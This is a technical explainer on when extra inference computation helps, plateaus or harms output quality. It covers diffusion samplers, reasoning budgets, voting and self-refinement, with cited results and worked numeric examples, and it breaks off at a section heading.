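# When More Inference Computation Makes AI Outputs Worse

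## What it means for extra inference computation to help, stop helping or do harm

Inference computation, also called test-time compute, is the computation an AI system uses to produce an output after training. In many systems the amount can vary because they work by repeating a step. An image generator removes a little more noise, or a language model writes more reasoning or revises its draft again. Extra repetitions usually improve the output at first. After a while they tend to stop helping, and in some cases they make the output worse. This matters to anyone paying for the computation, and to anyone who assumes, as many people do, that a system with more time will give a better answer.

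### Three loops

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and running a neural network on it repeatedly. If the prompt is a red bicycle against a white wall, the early updates determine roughly where the red goes, and the late ones add the spokes. Each update makes the picture slightly less noisy and is called a denoising step, so the natural unit of extra computation is one more step. Some samplers run the network twice per step, so researchers such as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, instead count network calls, which they call the "number of function evaluations" (NFE). A few steps can make a large difference. *FewStepRL* (2026) evaluates Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3, a score from a model trained to predict which images people prefer. The score rose from -4.49 at 4 steps to 9.96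 at 32, sharply up to 8 steps and more slowly after that.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before its final answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" too literally. If asked how many minutes there are between 9:40 and 11:15, the model might write that 9:40 to 10:00 is 20 minutes, 10:00 to 11:00 is 60 and 11:00 to 11:15 is 15, which makes 95, and then answer. It might also check the sum a second way before answering. The model writes text in pieces called tokens, and one more reasoning token is the smallest unit of extra computation.

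Users set an overall reasoning budget, either as a number of tokens or as an effort level such as low, medium or high. For the Claude models, a higher effort setting means longer thinking, more use of outside tools and more checking, according to a tutorial by their developer, Anthropic. The budget does not exactly determine how many tokens a model writes. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found a modest correlation between the budgets requested and the number of tokens that models wrote.

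The remaining loop is self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. For example, it might draft a meeting notice, see that the room number is missing, and rewrite the notice to include it. One more unit of computation is one more round of critique and rewriting. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the critique can also return "pass", in which case the first answer stands and the rest of the budget is unused.

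These units don't convert neatly into one another, and the choice of unit can decide which method looks better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with a vote among several shorter ones on a set of mathematics problems. The long chain used tokens more efficiently, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the short chains run in parallel.

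### One long attempt or many separate ones

That comparison is between sequential and parallel computation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines computation as sequential when later parts depend on earlier ones, and as parallel when the runs are independent. It also describes a way to force a model to do more sequential computation. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the marker that would end it and may add the word "Wait", so the model continues.

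The loops above are sequential, but any of them can also run in parallel. For instance, Ma and colleagues generated images from many starting noises and kept the ones that scored best.

Sequential and parallel runs can go wrong in different places. In a sequential run, an early mistake feeds into every later step, and a later step can overwrite a good intermediate result. In a parallel run, attempts can't damage one another, so a correct answer remains available and harm can only come from the final choice. Yang and colleagues, for example, had Qwen3-Next write three answers to each of 60 mathematics problems and then pick one. At least one answer was correct for 38 problems, but the model submitted a correct answer for only 30, compared with 31 for a single attempt.

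Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that revising one answer can suit easier problems, where the first attempt is probably on the right track, while harder problems may need several separate attempts with different approaches.

### Where the belief came from

An August 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues is one of the two main sources of the belief that more inference computation gives better answers. They tested whether extra inference computation could let a small language model match a larger one on competition-style mathematics. On problems that the small model already solved some of the time, it could beat a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra inference computation helped very little.

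OpenAI released o1, the model that popularised reasoning models, a month later. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) stated that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking, and showed that its accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rose with computation. Accuracy averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months after o1, with a published training recipe. By July 2026, according to Raschka, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings.

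The o1 announcement plots computation on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain along the smooth climb took a multiple of the computation before it. The appendix also contains a small exception to the trend. On the biology part of a science test, o1 scored 69.2% with a single attempt and 68.4% with a vote among 64 attempts. A gap that small could easily be chance, and voting helped in physics and chemistry. Still, "consistently" described the overall trend, not every subset of questions.

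### Four shapes of return

Output quality can change in several ways as inference computation increases. Returns are *diminishing* when each extra unit of computation still improves quality, but by less than the one before. They are *saturating* when the improvement shrinks to about nothing. The relationship is *non-monotonic* when quality rises up to some point and then falls. *Inverse scaling* means that quality falls throughout the measured range.

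A single curve can show all four. These numbers are invented:

| Computation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 58 | 68 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 69 | 60 |

Returns diminish up to 16 units, with successive doublings adding 18, 10, 5 and 2 points, and the score is saturated from 16 to 32. The row as a whole is non-monotonic, but an experimenter who started at 32 would see 75, 69 and 60 and report inverse scaling, while one who stopped at 16 would report that more computation always helps. Both would be right about the range they measured. Because the label depends on that range as well as on the system, it helps to check where the measurements behind any reported curve began and ended.

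Current models show the early parts of the curve clearly. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on 50 very hard programming tasks, with maximum effort costing about 3.5 times as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions, the newer Fable 5.1 rose from about 53% to about 61%, but the last increase in effort added half a point and cost 46% more. That gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the curve appears flat at that end. Martin, who writes for Anthropic, also warns that high effort can lower the quality of answers.

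Because of this noise, a drop in accuracy needs to pass a threshold before it counts as a downturn. Gema and colleagues called a trend inverse only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They called a change of more than 2% with overlapping intervals noisy, and a change under 2% flat. By that standard, they found no inverse scaling on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks and had to build special tasks to produce it.

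### Averages and single questions

Average accuracy can rise while the answers to some questions get worse. Yang and colleagues compared making one attempt with generating three answers and choosing one, across five models and 60 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points on average. Of the 300 pairs of model and problem, 24 changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. They ran each method once per problem, so some of those 12 losses are probably due to chance. But in each of those 12 cases, a user would still have received a worse answer from the method that used more computation.

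The average can also turn downwards although no single question has a turning point. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked this out for majority voting. Take questions with two possible answers, and let half of them be easy, meaning that the model is right 80% of the time, and half hard, meaning 40%. Voting amplifies whatever the model already leans towards:

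| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Hard questions | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Average | 60.0% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% |

Adding votes always raises accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones. The gains outweigh the losses at first, but accuracy on the easy questions nears 100% while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling. Average accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and then falls towards 50%, where every easy question is right and every hard one is wrong.

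With α for the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ for the chance of a correct answer on an easy and a hard one, Chen and colleagues give the best number of votes in such a case as

K = 2 · log( α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ) / log( p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) )

which comes to 5.4 here, before rounding to an odd number. They also measured the rise and fall with a real model, GPT-3.5, on high-school physics questions. That model is long out of date, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. It needs only a mixture of questions, some of which the model gets wrong more often than right.

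### Every downturn is a downturn in some measure

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, so whether extra computation appears to help or harm can depend on what counts as an answer. In the programming tasks of Yang and colleagues, the method with three candidates scored 8.6 points below a single attempt. Many of the losses came from runs in which the judging stage returned no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing and was marked wrong. When the researchers instead submitted the first available program in those cases, the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6, with the same programs and the same computation.

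For images the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It compares two sets of pictures, one real and one generated. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set one then computes the average list μ and the covariance Σ, a table of how the numbers vary and vary together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated one,

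FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of the table. Lower is better. If there were just one number per picture, the formula would shrink to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the spreads. Suppose that this number is how many objects a picture contains. Real photographs average five objects, generated ones four, and the spreads agree, so the distance is 1. Now let extra denoising steps give cleaner pictures with three objects on average. The distance rises to 4, even if every single picture looks better.

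Something close to this happens in practice. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. Quality per image, as scored by ImageReward, a model of human preferences, generally rose with more steps. FID improved when the real pictures were faces but got worse when they came from COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes, or from two other varied collections. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found that two thirds of the increase in FID for COCO lay along one direction in those 2,048 numbers, running from crowded scenes towards simple pictures of a single subject.

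The extra steps did harm if the aim was a set of pictures as varied and busy as those in COCO, but probably not if the aim was one good picture. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that FID is also sensitive to how software resizes and compresses images, so much so that degraded pictures can score better. Preference scores have limits too. FewStepRL found them less sensitive than visual inspection to some improvements from extra steps. A decline in several different kinds of measure is much better evidence of harm than a decline in FID alone.

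### The simplest model with a turning point

Why would a repeated step ever do net harm, if it does some good each time? The smallest model that allows it has two terms. Let a system start with an error of size A. Each round multiplies what is left of that error by a factor r, smaller than 1, and each round also adds a fixed amount c of new error. After K rounds the total is

E(K) = A·r^K + c·K

Take r = 0.5 and c = 0.02, so that a round halves the old error and adds two hundredths of new error. The table follows one system that starts with an error of 1 and another that starts with 0.25:

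| Rounds K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.185 | 0.1425 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| A = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.1025 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.142 |

With A = 1, the best stopping point is five rounds. After K rounds, the next round removes A·r^K·(1 − r) of the old error, so it reduces the total error only if that amount exceeds c. The fifth round removes 0.031, which is more than the 0.02 it adds, but a sixth would remove only 0.016.

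With A = 0.25, the best stopping point is three rounds. Two halvings would reduce the original error to a quarter, so starting there moves the optimum exactly two rounds earlier. The system that starts out better should therefore stop sooner. Running it for five rounds, the best number for the weaker system, would leave it with more error than stopping at three. If A is below 0.04, even the first round does net harm, so there is inverse scaling from the start. If c is zero, more rounds never increase the error, but each one reduces it by less than the round before.

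This is only an illustration. In real systems r and c may vary, and an error in a picture or a proof is rarely a single number. The most important assumption is that new errors accumulate and no later round repairs them. Suppose instead that each round halves all the error present, including what earlier rounds introduced, and then adds its 0.02. The error of a system that starts at 1 then falls towards c/(1 − r) = 0.04 and never rises. So a loop that adds error at every step may have no turning point if later steps also shrink the errors that earlier steps added. The two-term form does appear in a theorem about Restart, a sampling method for diffusion models, which bounds the error with one term that shrinks with repetition and another that grows with the number of rounds.

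## Denoising steps in diffusion samplers: truncation error and learned error

Diffusion models are useful for studying why more computation can make outputs worse, because each denoising step approximates a small piece of a known equation. Researchers can therefore separate the error from taking too few steps, which more steps remove, from the network's own error, which would remain even with infinitely many steps.

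### Sampling as solving an equation

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise of varying strength to real pictures and train a network to recover the originals. The noise level t is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and D(x, t) is the network's output for a noisy picture x. Many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, and the network learns to output their average. This average is close to the true original when t is small, but approaches the average of the whole training set, a blur, when t is large.

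This is why samplers don't normally jump from pure noise to a finished picture (researchers train consistency models, which the next section covers, to do just that). A sampler moves part of the way towards D(x, t), runs the network on the slightly cleaner picture, gets a slightly sharper target and moves again. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write this movement as

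dx/dt = (x − D(x, t)) / t

The right-hand side gives the direction and speed at which the picture should change as t falls to zero. The equation is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and a sampler that follows it is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. With a perfect network and an exact solution, the finished pictures would have the same distribution as the real ones.

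There is also a form that adds fresh noise along the way, called a stochastic differential equation, or SDE:

dx = 2 · (x − D(x, t)) / t · dt + √(2t) · dW

Here dW is a tiny random push. Each step removes twice as much noise as the ODE step and then adds some fresh noise back, so the noise level falls at the same rate. In theory the SDE produces the same distribution of pictures as the ODE, although two runs from the same starting noise end in different pictures.

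### Truncation error

A computer can follow either equation only in finite steps. The simplest way is Euler's method, which calculates the slope at the current point, moves in a straight line for a short interval h, and repeats. If the true path curves, each straight piece ends slightly off it. Truncation error is the error from replacing the continuous path with finite steps. Local error is the error added by a single step, and global error is the error accumulated by the end of the run.

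For the ODE, Euler's method with step size h has a local error of order h², written O(h²), so halving the step size cuts the local error to about a quarter. But covering the same range of noise levels then takes twice as many steps, so the global error is O(h) and falls only by about half. Karras and colleagues prefer Heun's method, which takes an Euler step, calculates the slope where that step landed, and then redoes the step with the average of the two slopes. This needs two network calls per step, but the local error is O(h³) and the global error O(h²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the global error to about a quarter.

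Added noise makes the equation harder to solve accurately. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the local error of the Euler method for SDEs as O(h^1.5), where h is the step size, and bounds its accumulated error by O(√h). Halving that bound takes four times as many steps.

A diffusion sampler covers the same range, from pure noise to none, however many steps it takes. Adding steps therefore makes each one shorter, which reduces the total truncation error. If quality falls as the number of steps grows, something other than truncation error must be the cause.

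The placement of the steps matters as well as their number. Karras and colleagues found a spacing that made the truncation error nearly equal at every step, but they got much better images by taking shorter steps near the end, where little noise remains. Errors there seem to reduce image quality more, probably because few steps are left to correct them. Together with Heun's method and a better schedule, this spacing reduced the network calls needed for high-quality results by factors of 3.2, 7.3 and 300 on three existing models.

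### Learned error

A trained network is only an approximation of the ideal D. The difference is the learned error, and shorter steps do not remove it.

Extra steps don't multiply the learned error in an ODE sampler either. Suppose the slope is always wrong by an amount e. A step of length h then moves the picture h·e too far, and N steps that cover a range T move it N·h·e = T·e too far, whatever N is.

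An example with a single number in place of a picture shows both errors at once. Let the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ideal denoiser is then D(x, t) = x/(1 + t²), and one can calculate the standard deviation of the numbers that Euler's method produces, here with equal steps from t = 3 down to 0. The correct value is 1. The other two rows use faulty denoisers, which remove 5% too much or 5% too little noise every time:

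| Steps | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Removes 5% too much | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Removes 5% too little | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 |

With the ideal denoiser, each doubling of the number of steps roughly halves the result's distance from 1. With the denoiser that removes too much noise, the result keeps improving with more steps, but by less and less, and levels off at 0.94.

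The denoiser that removes too little noise gives its best result at 24 steps and gets worse with more. The truncation error from Euler's method makes the spread too small, while the denoiser's learned error makes it too large, so the two nearly cancel at 24 steps. Further steps remove the truncation error that was offsetting the learned error.

So learned error can cause a downturn even in a deterministic sampler where nothing accumulates. But this downturn is limited, because the total error levels off at the learned error.

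### Exposure bias

The usual explanation for downturns in diffusion sampling is exposure bias, a mismatch between the network's inputs in training and in sampling. The network trains on real pictures with noise added, but during sampling it works from its own earlier outputs, which contain errors. The term comes from research on text generation, where a model trains on sentences written by people and then has to continue its own.

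Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, proposed that longer runs suffer more from it. They worked with ADM, a noise-adding diffusion model from 2021, which they trained with 1,000 steps and then ran with fewer. These are its FID scores on five collections of small pictures, each from 50,000 generated images (lower is better):

| Steps | 80 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
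|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 3.63 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels (many kinds of object) | 4.61 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 3.60 |
| LSUN tower (towers) | 4.17 | 3.50 | 3.31 | 3.39 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.75 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 17.00 | 14.52 | 9.55 | 9.65 |

On four of the five collections, ADM's FID was worse with the full 1,000 steps than with 300, but only by 0.6% to 2.4%, which could be chance. On CIFAR-10, going from 100 to 300 steps lowered FID by 0.42, and going on to 1,000 raised it by 0.04. On CelebA, the exception, FID kept falling up to 1,000 steps. Ning and colleagues also report sFID, a variant that is more sensitive to how things are arranged within a picture, and it was better with 1,000 steps than with 300 on all five collections. The clearest conclusion is that the last 700 steps brought little benefit.

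A second experiment by Ning and colleagues appears to show a much larger effect. They took real ImageNet pictures, added noise for a given number of steps, and had ADM remove it in the same number. FID was 0.98 after 100 reverse steps, 1.81 after 300, 2.59 after 500 and 3.54 after 1,000. They interpret this increase as error accumulating over longer runs.

But the longer runs also start from noisier pictures. After 100 steps of noise, most of the original is still there and the network only has to restore some detail, while after 1,000 steps nothing is left and it has to generate a whole picture. This difference would raise FID even if the number of steps had no effect of its own. The table above controls for it by fixing the starting noise and varying only the number of steps. In that table, FID on ImageNet is 3.58 with 300 steps and 3.60 with 1,000.

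The experiment does support the narrower claim that exposure bias exists and that reducing it improves the pictures considerably. Ning and colleagues retrained ADM with a little extra noise on its inputs, to imitate the errors it would meet during sampling, and left the training target unchanged. In the same test, the retrained model scored 2.74 after 1,000 steps, compared with 3.54 for the original. This comparison is sound because both models started from equally noisy pictures.

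Whether it grows with the number of steps is less clear. If it caused the downturn, retraining should have removed or at least reduced the downturn. That happened on FFHQ, where the retrained model's FID improved from 3.74 at 300 steps to 2.98 at 1,000. But over the same range, its FID rose from 2.67 to 2.76 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.87 on ImageNet, and both increases were larger than the original model's.

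A follow-up, Ning, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, traced exposure bias to the network's error in predicting the clean picture. If that error has standard deviation e, one step adds the following extra variance to the next input:

( √ᾱ · β / (1 − ᾱ′) · e )²

Here β is the amount of noise the step deals with, and ᾱ and ᾱ′ measure how much of the original signal remains after and before the step. As a result, the sampler's pictures are noisier than the training pictures at the same stage, and the network then overestimates the noise. Dividing its noise estimate by a number slightly above 1 corrects much of this without retraining. With 100 steps on CIFAR-10, this lowered FID from 3.37 to 2.17.

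The formula doesn't imply that longer runs accumulate more error, though. With ten times as many steps, β is about a tenth as large, so each step adds about a hundredth of the variance. If the errors of different steps are independent, the total variance falls to about a tenth. If they all point the same way, it stays about the same. This pattern fits the gains from the correction, which lowered FID on CIFAR-10 by 6.05 with 20 steps, 1.94 with 50 and 1.20 with 100. Exposure bias seems to do the most damage in short runs, so it is a doubtful explanation for 1,000 steps being worse than 300. The near-cancellation in the one-number example would explain a downturn of that size just as well, and so would chance.

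### Contraction and Restart sampling

The SDE's fresh noise increases truncation error, but it can also repair earlier mistakes. Suppose an error has left a picture slightly different from the one an exact sampler would have produced. Adding strong noise to both pictures makes them hard to tell apart, and the network treats them almost alike from then on.

This effect, in which a step shrinks errors that are already present, is called contraction. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is added to two points a distance d apart, the two resulting distributions overlap by 2Q(d/(2s)), where Q(r) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r. The overlap is 62% if d equals s, 32% if d is twice s, and 5% if d is four times s. The noise therefore erases small errors easily but has little effect on errors much larger than s.

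Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why ODE samplers tend to win when there are few steps and SDE samplers when there are many. Their first theorem considers a stretch of the run from noise level t_max down to t_min:

ODE: W₁ ≤ B · TV + O(δ + ε) · (t_max − t_min)

SDE: W₁ ≤ (1 − λe^(−U)) · B · TV + O(√(δ·t_max) + ε) · (t_max − t_min)

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the generated pictures would have to move for their distribution to match the true one. TV, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the two distributions already differ at t_max. B is the largest possible distance between two pictures, δ is the step size, and ε bounds the learned error. U depends on the network and the noise levels.

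In both lines, the first term is old error and the second is new error. The ODE carries the old error through in full but adds little truncation error, while the SDE adds more truncation error but shrinks the old error by the factor in front. As δ goes to zero, the truncation errors vanish and the SDE has the smaller bound.

Restart sampling is an attempt to get both advantages. It works as follows:

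1. Follow the ODE from pure noise down to a low noise level t_min.
2. Add a large amount of fresh noise in one go, which takes the picture back up to t_max. This needs no network calls.
3. Follow the ODE from t_max down to t_min again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K restarts, then follow the ODE to zero noise.

In one configuration for CIFAR-10, t_min was 0.06, t_max was 0.30 and K was 10, for a total of 75 network calls. The second theorem gives the bound

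W₁ ≤ (1 − λ)^K · B · TV + (K + 1) · O(δ + ε) · (t_max − t_min)

As K increases, the old error shrinks and the new error grows, as in the previous section's two-term model, so the bound suggests that there is an optimal number of restarts. The theorem assumes that K stays below a certain limit because the second term, in full, also contains a factor that grows exponentially with K.

An upper bound with a turning point does not prove that the error has one, and this bound is extremely loose. In the theorem, λ is 2Q(B / 2s), where s is the standard deviation of the noise that a restart adds. This value covers the worst case, in which the two pictures have nothing in common. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a rough calculation with the settings above puts λ below 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰, which is practically no contraction. Actual errors are much smaller than B, so the contraction may be strong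 in practice, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

The error also can't keep growing in proportion to K. The proof shows that restarts bring any two versions of the process closer together, so repeating them drives the output towards one fixed distribution. The error must eventually level off at that distribution's distance from the real data. It could still fall and then rise before levelling off, for example if restarts quickly repair misplaced shapes but slowly wear away fine detail.

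When Xu and colleagues varied K on CIFAR-10, FID first improved and then got worse. The turning point came at a smaller K for EDM, a stronger model by Karras and colleagues, as the two-term model predicts for a system that starts with less error. Xu and colleagues recommend more restarts for weaker or smaller networks, but they have no principled way to choose K and set it by trial.

### Too much added noise

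The sampler that Karras and colleagues designed raises the noise level a little before each step and then takes a Heun step down to a lower level. They had already found that too much of this made pictures gradually lose detail, with every dataset and network they tried. Colours also became oversaturated when the sampler added noise at very high or very low noise levels.

They then repeated the experiment with an exact denoiser, which can be calculated directly from a training set without a neural network, and the damage did not appear. This is strong evidence that the harm comes from applying an imperfect network repeatedly, not from the noise itself. Karras and colleagues suspect that trained networks tend to remove slightly too much noise because they learn to output averages. Each round of adding and removing noise would then remove a little detail. It helped to add noise only at intermediate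 noise levels and to make it slightly stronger than the theory prescribes.

As with Restart, the best amount of noise depended on the network. Adding noise helped an older CIFAR-10 model a great deal, but any amount of it made FID worse for their own better-trained model. On the more varied ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, their improved model still benefited from noise, but the best amount was much lower than for the older model.

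These comparisons show that correcting earlier errors has a downside, and that a good network gains less from the correction. They don't show that more computation does harm, because they all used 256 steps and 511 network calls. In Restart, however, each additional round of noise requires more network calls, so the downside grows with computation.

### High step counts in 2026

*Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (Esteves and Makadia, Google, 2026) shows the clearest recent downturn in quality as steps are added. A noise schedule is the list of noise levels that a sampler visits. Ordinary schedules waste steps at levels where the picture is already pure noise or where the noise is too faint to matter. Esteves and Makadia predict how a picture's contrast will divide between coarse shapes and fine detail, and choose a narrower range of noise levels to suit. This greatly improves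 results with few steps, but quality also peaks at a low number of steps.

They tested this most thoroughly with a large model on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. The baseline in the table is SiD2, a model with nearly the same design and an ordinary schedule. The setting γ controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds after each step:

| Steps | 32 | 64 | 128 | 160 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
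|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New schedule, γ = 0.3 | 5.50 | 2.34 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.85 | | | |
| New schedule, γ = 0.5 | 12.9 | 5.88 | 2.99 | | 1.58 | 1.28 | | | |
| Baseline | 13.3 | 6.27 | 2.96 | | 1.61 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

With the new schedule and the usual γ, FID rose from 1.30 at 160 steps to 1.85 at 512, an increase of 42%, which is far larger than any in the ADM results. The baseline also got worse beyond 512 steps, but only by 10% with eight times the computation. Esteves and Makadia conclude that the new schedule only made the problem appear sooner.

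They attribute the rise to a loss of diversity rather than image quality. They saw no decline in the pictures themselves, and the inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied objects, barely changed. Precision and recall are more direct measures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that have a generated counterpart. If only diversity suffered, recall should fall and precision should stay about the same.

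Recall and precision both hardly changed. Between 160 and 512 steps, recall fell from 0.642 to 0.637 and precision from 0.731 to 0.721. From 128 to 512 steps, recall fell by 0.011 and precision by 0.008. For the baseline, recall fell by 0.003 between 512 and 4,096 steps while precision rose by 0.005, which fits the diversity explanation better, but the differences are very small. The evidence for lost diversity therefore comes largely from visual inspection and from what happened when the sampler added more noise.

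Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 removed the rise. FID fell all the way to 512 steps, the most tested with γ = 0.5, where it reached 1.28. That is 0.02 better than the previous best, which took 160 steps. This fits with contraction, since more fresh noise can repair more error and also makes the pictures more varied. But the change made results much worse at lower step counts, and it may have only postponed the rise. Up to 512 steps, the scores with γ = 0.5 are almost the same as the baseline's, and the baseline gets worse beyond that point.

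Guidance may also contribute. This common technique exaggerates the influence of the label or prompt on each step, usually making the images less varied. Even with a perfect network, solving the guided equation exactly would therefore not reproduce the distribution of real pictures, and more steps would bring the sampler closer to the wrong distribution. Esteves and Makadia apply guidance during only part of the run, and small changes to that part moved FID between 1.32 and 1.57 in a test at 256×256 pixels. It would be useful to know whether the downturn persists when the guidance is adjusted for each number of steps.

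Output quality began to fall at even fewer steps in text-to-image models. With the new schedule, FID was best (7.08) at 96 steps and rose to 7.83 by 256. With the baseline, it was best (7.56) at 160 steps and rose to 7.85 by 256. These models were trained on far more data than the ImageNet models, so Esteves and Makadia conjecture that stronger models suffer more from excessive steps. They add that the ImageNet decline was also clearest where the largest model had the easiest task.

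The earlier turning point for EDM under Restart fits the conjecture too. But the text-to-image comparison is weak evidence. Those models also differ from the ImageNet ones in task and resolution, and their FID uses COCO as the reference set. Lee and Pak saw FID against COCO worsen with more steps while individual pictures improved. Consistent with this, sFID kept improving up to 256 steps for both text-to-image models. Testing the conjecture would require training models of different strength on the same data and scoring them against the same reference set.

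### Runs that level off

In other experiments, extra steps did no harm. Xu and colleagues ran EDM on CIFAR-10 with the deterministic Heun sampler and got an FID of 1.97 with both 35 and 63 network calls. Another model, PFGM++, scored 1.91 both times. Ning and colleagues tested DDIM, a sampler with an adjustable amount of added noise. With no added noise, FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.21 at 10 steps to 4.66 at 100 and 4.29 at 1,000. It also fell throughout at an intermediate noise setting, from 17.24 to 4.45.

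Theory gives a reason to expect this. Wang, He and Tao (2024) point out in *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* that most analyses of diffusion sampling assume the network has a certain accuracy and then bound the error of the finished pictures. The ODE bound by Xu and colleagues is an example. As the step size δ goes to zero, the δ term disappears, leaving the ε term and any error present at the start of the run. No term grows with the number of steps. Wang, He and Tao analysed training and sampling together and found that the better step placement depends on how well the network has learned.

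Every downturn above came from a sampler that adds noise, while the purely deterministic runs levelled off or kept improving. This fits the view that a downturn usually needs both an imperfect network and repeated noise. But DDIM with some noise also kept improving, and a deterministic sampler can turn downwards if its errors happen to cancel at some point, as in the one-number example. For someone generating pictures, a plateau and a small downturn lead to much the same decision. Once the curve is flat, more denoising steps are at best a waste, and it makes more sense to use the computation for something else, such as the search over starting noises by Ma and colleagues.

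## Distilled samplers, text-diffusion models and looped networks

When an ordinary diffusion sampler takes more steps, each step gets shorter, and the network has trained on every noise level involved. Training prepares some other models less well for extra steps or passes. A consistency model learns to generate an image in one step, and a looped network often trains with a fixed number of passes through its layers, but users can run either model for more. Text-diffusion models are closer to ordinary image samplers, but a late step can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

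### Consistency models

Consistency models, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, map any point on an ODE path directly to the clean picture at the end of that path. They are called consistency models because they are trained to map all points on one path to the same picture. In the distillation variant, an existing diffusion model supplies the paths.

The sampler can produce a picture in one jump from pure noise. To use more computation, it mixes that picture with a smaller amount of fresh noise and jumps again. It can repeat this with less noise each time.

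As in Restart sampling, the fresh noise hides part of the earlier error, and the network then predicts the picture again. But every jump goes all the way to a clean picture, however many jumps there are, so the error of each jump need not shrink the way the error of an ordinary denoising step does when the step gets shorter.

An example with single numbers in place of pictures shows how the error can build up. Let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation c = 0.5. Here t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (no noise), and a noisy sample is (1 − t) times a clean one plus t times noise with standard deviation 1. The ideal jump then only has to rescale the sample:

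f*(x, t) = c · x / √(t² + (1 − t)²c²)

The square root is the standard deviation that noisy samples should have at t. Suppose a model's outputs are always 2% too large. Each jump then moves the standard deviation of the result further from the correct value of 0.5. The first jump, from t = 1, gives 0.510. The sampler then adds noise at t = 0.5, and the mixture has a standard deviation of 0.5613 instead of 0.5590, which is 0.4% too high. The next jump keeps this excess and adds its own 2%, giving 0.512. At t = 0.25 the mixture contains less noise, so the earlier error has a larger effect. The mixture's standard deviation is 1.7% too high, and the third jump gives 0.519.

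### The theorem in *Align Your Flow*

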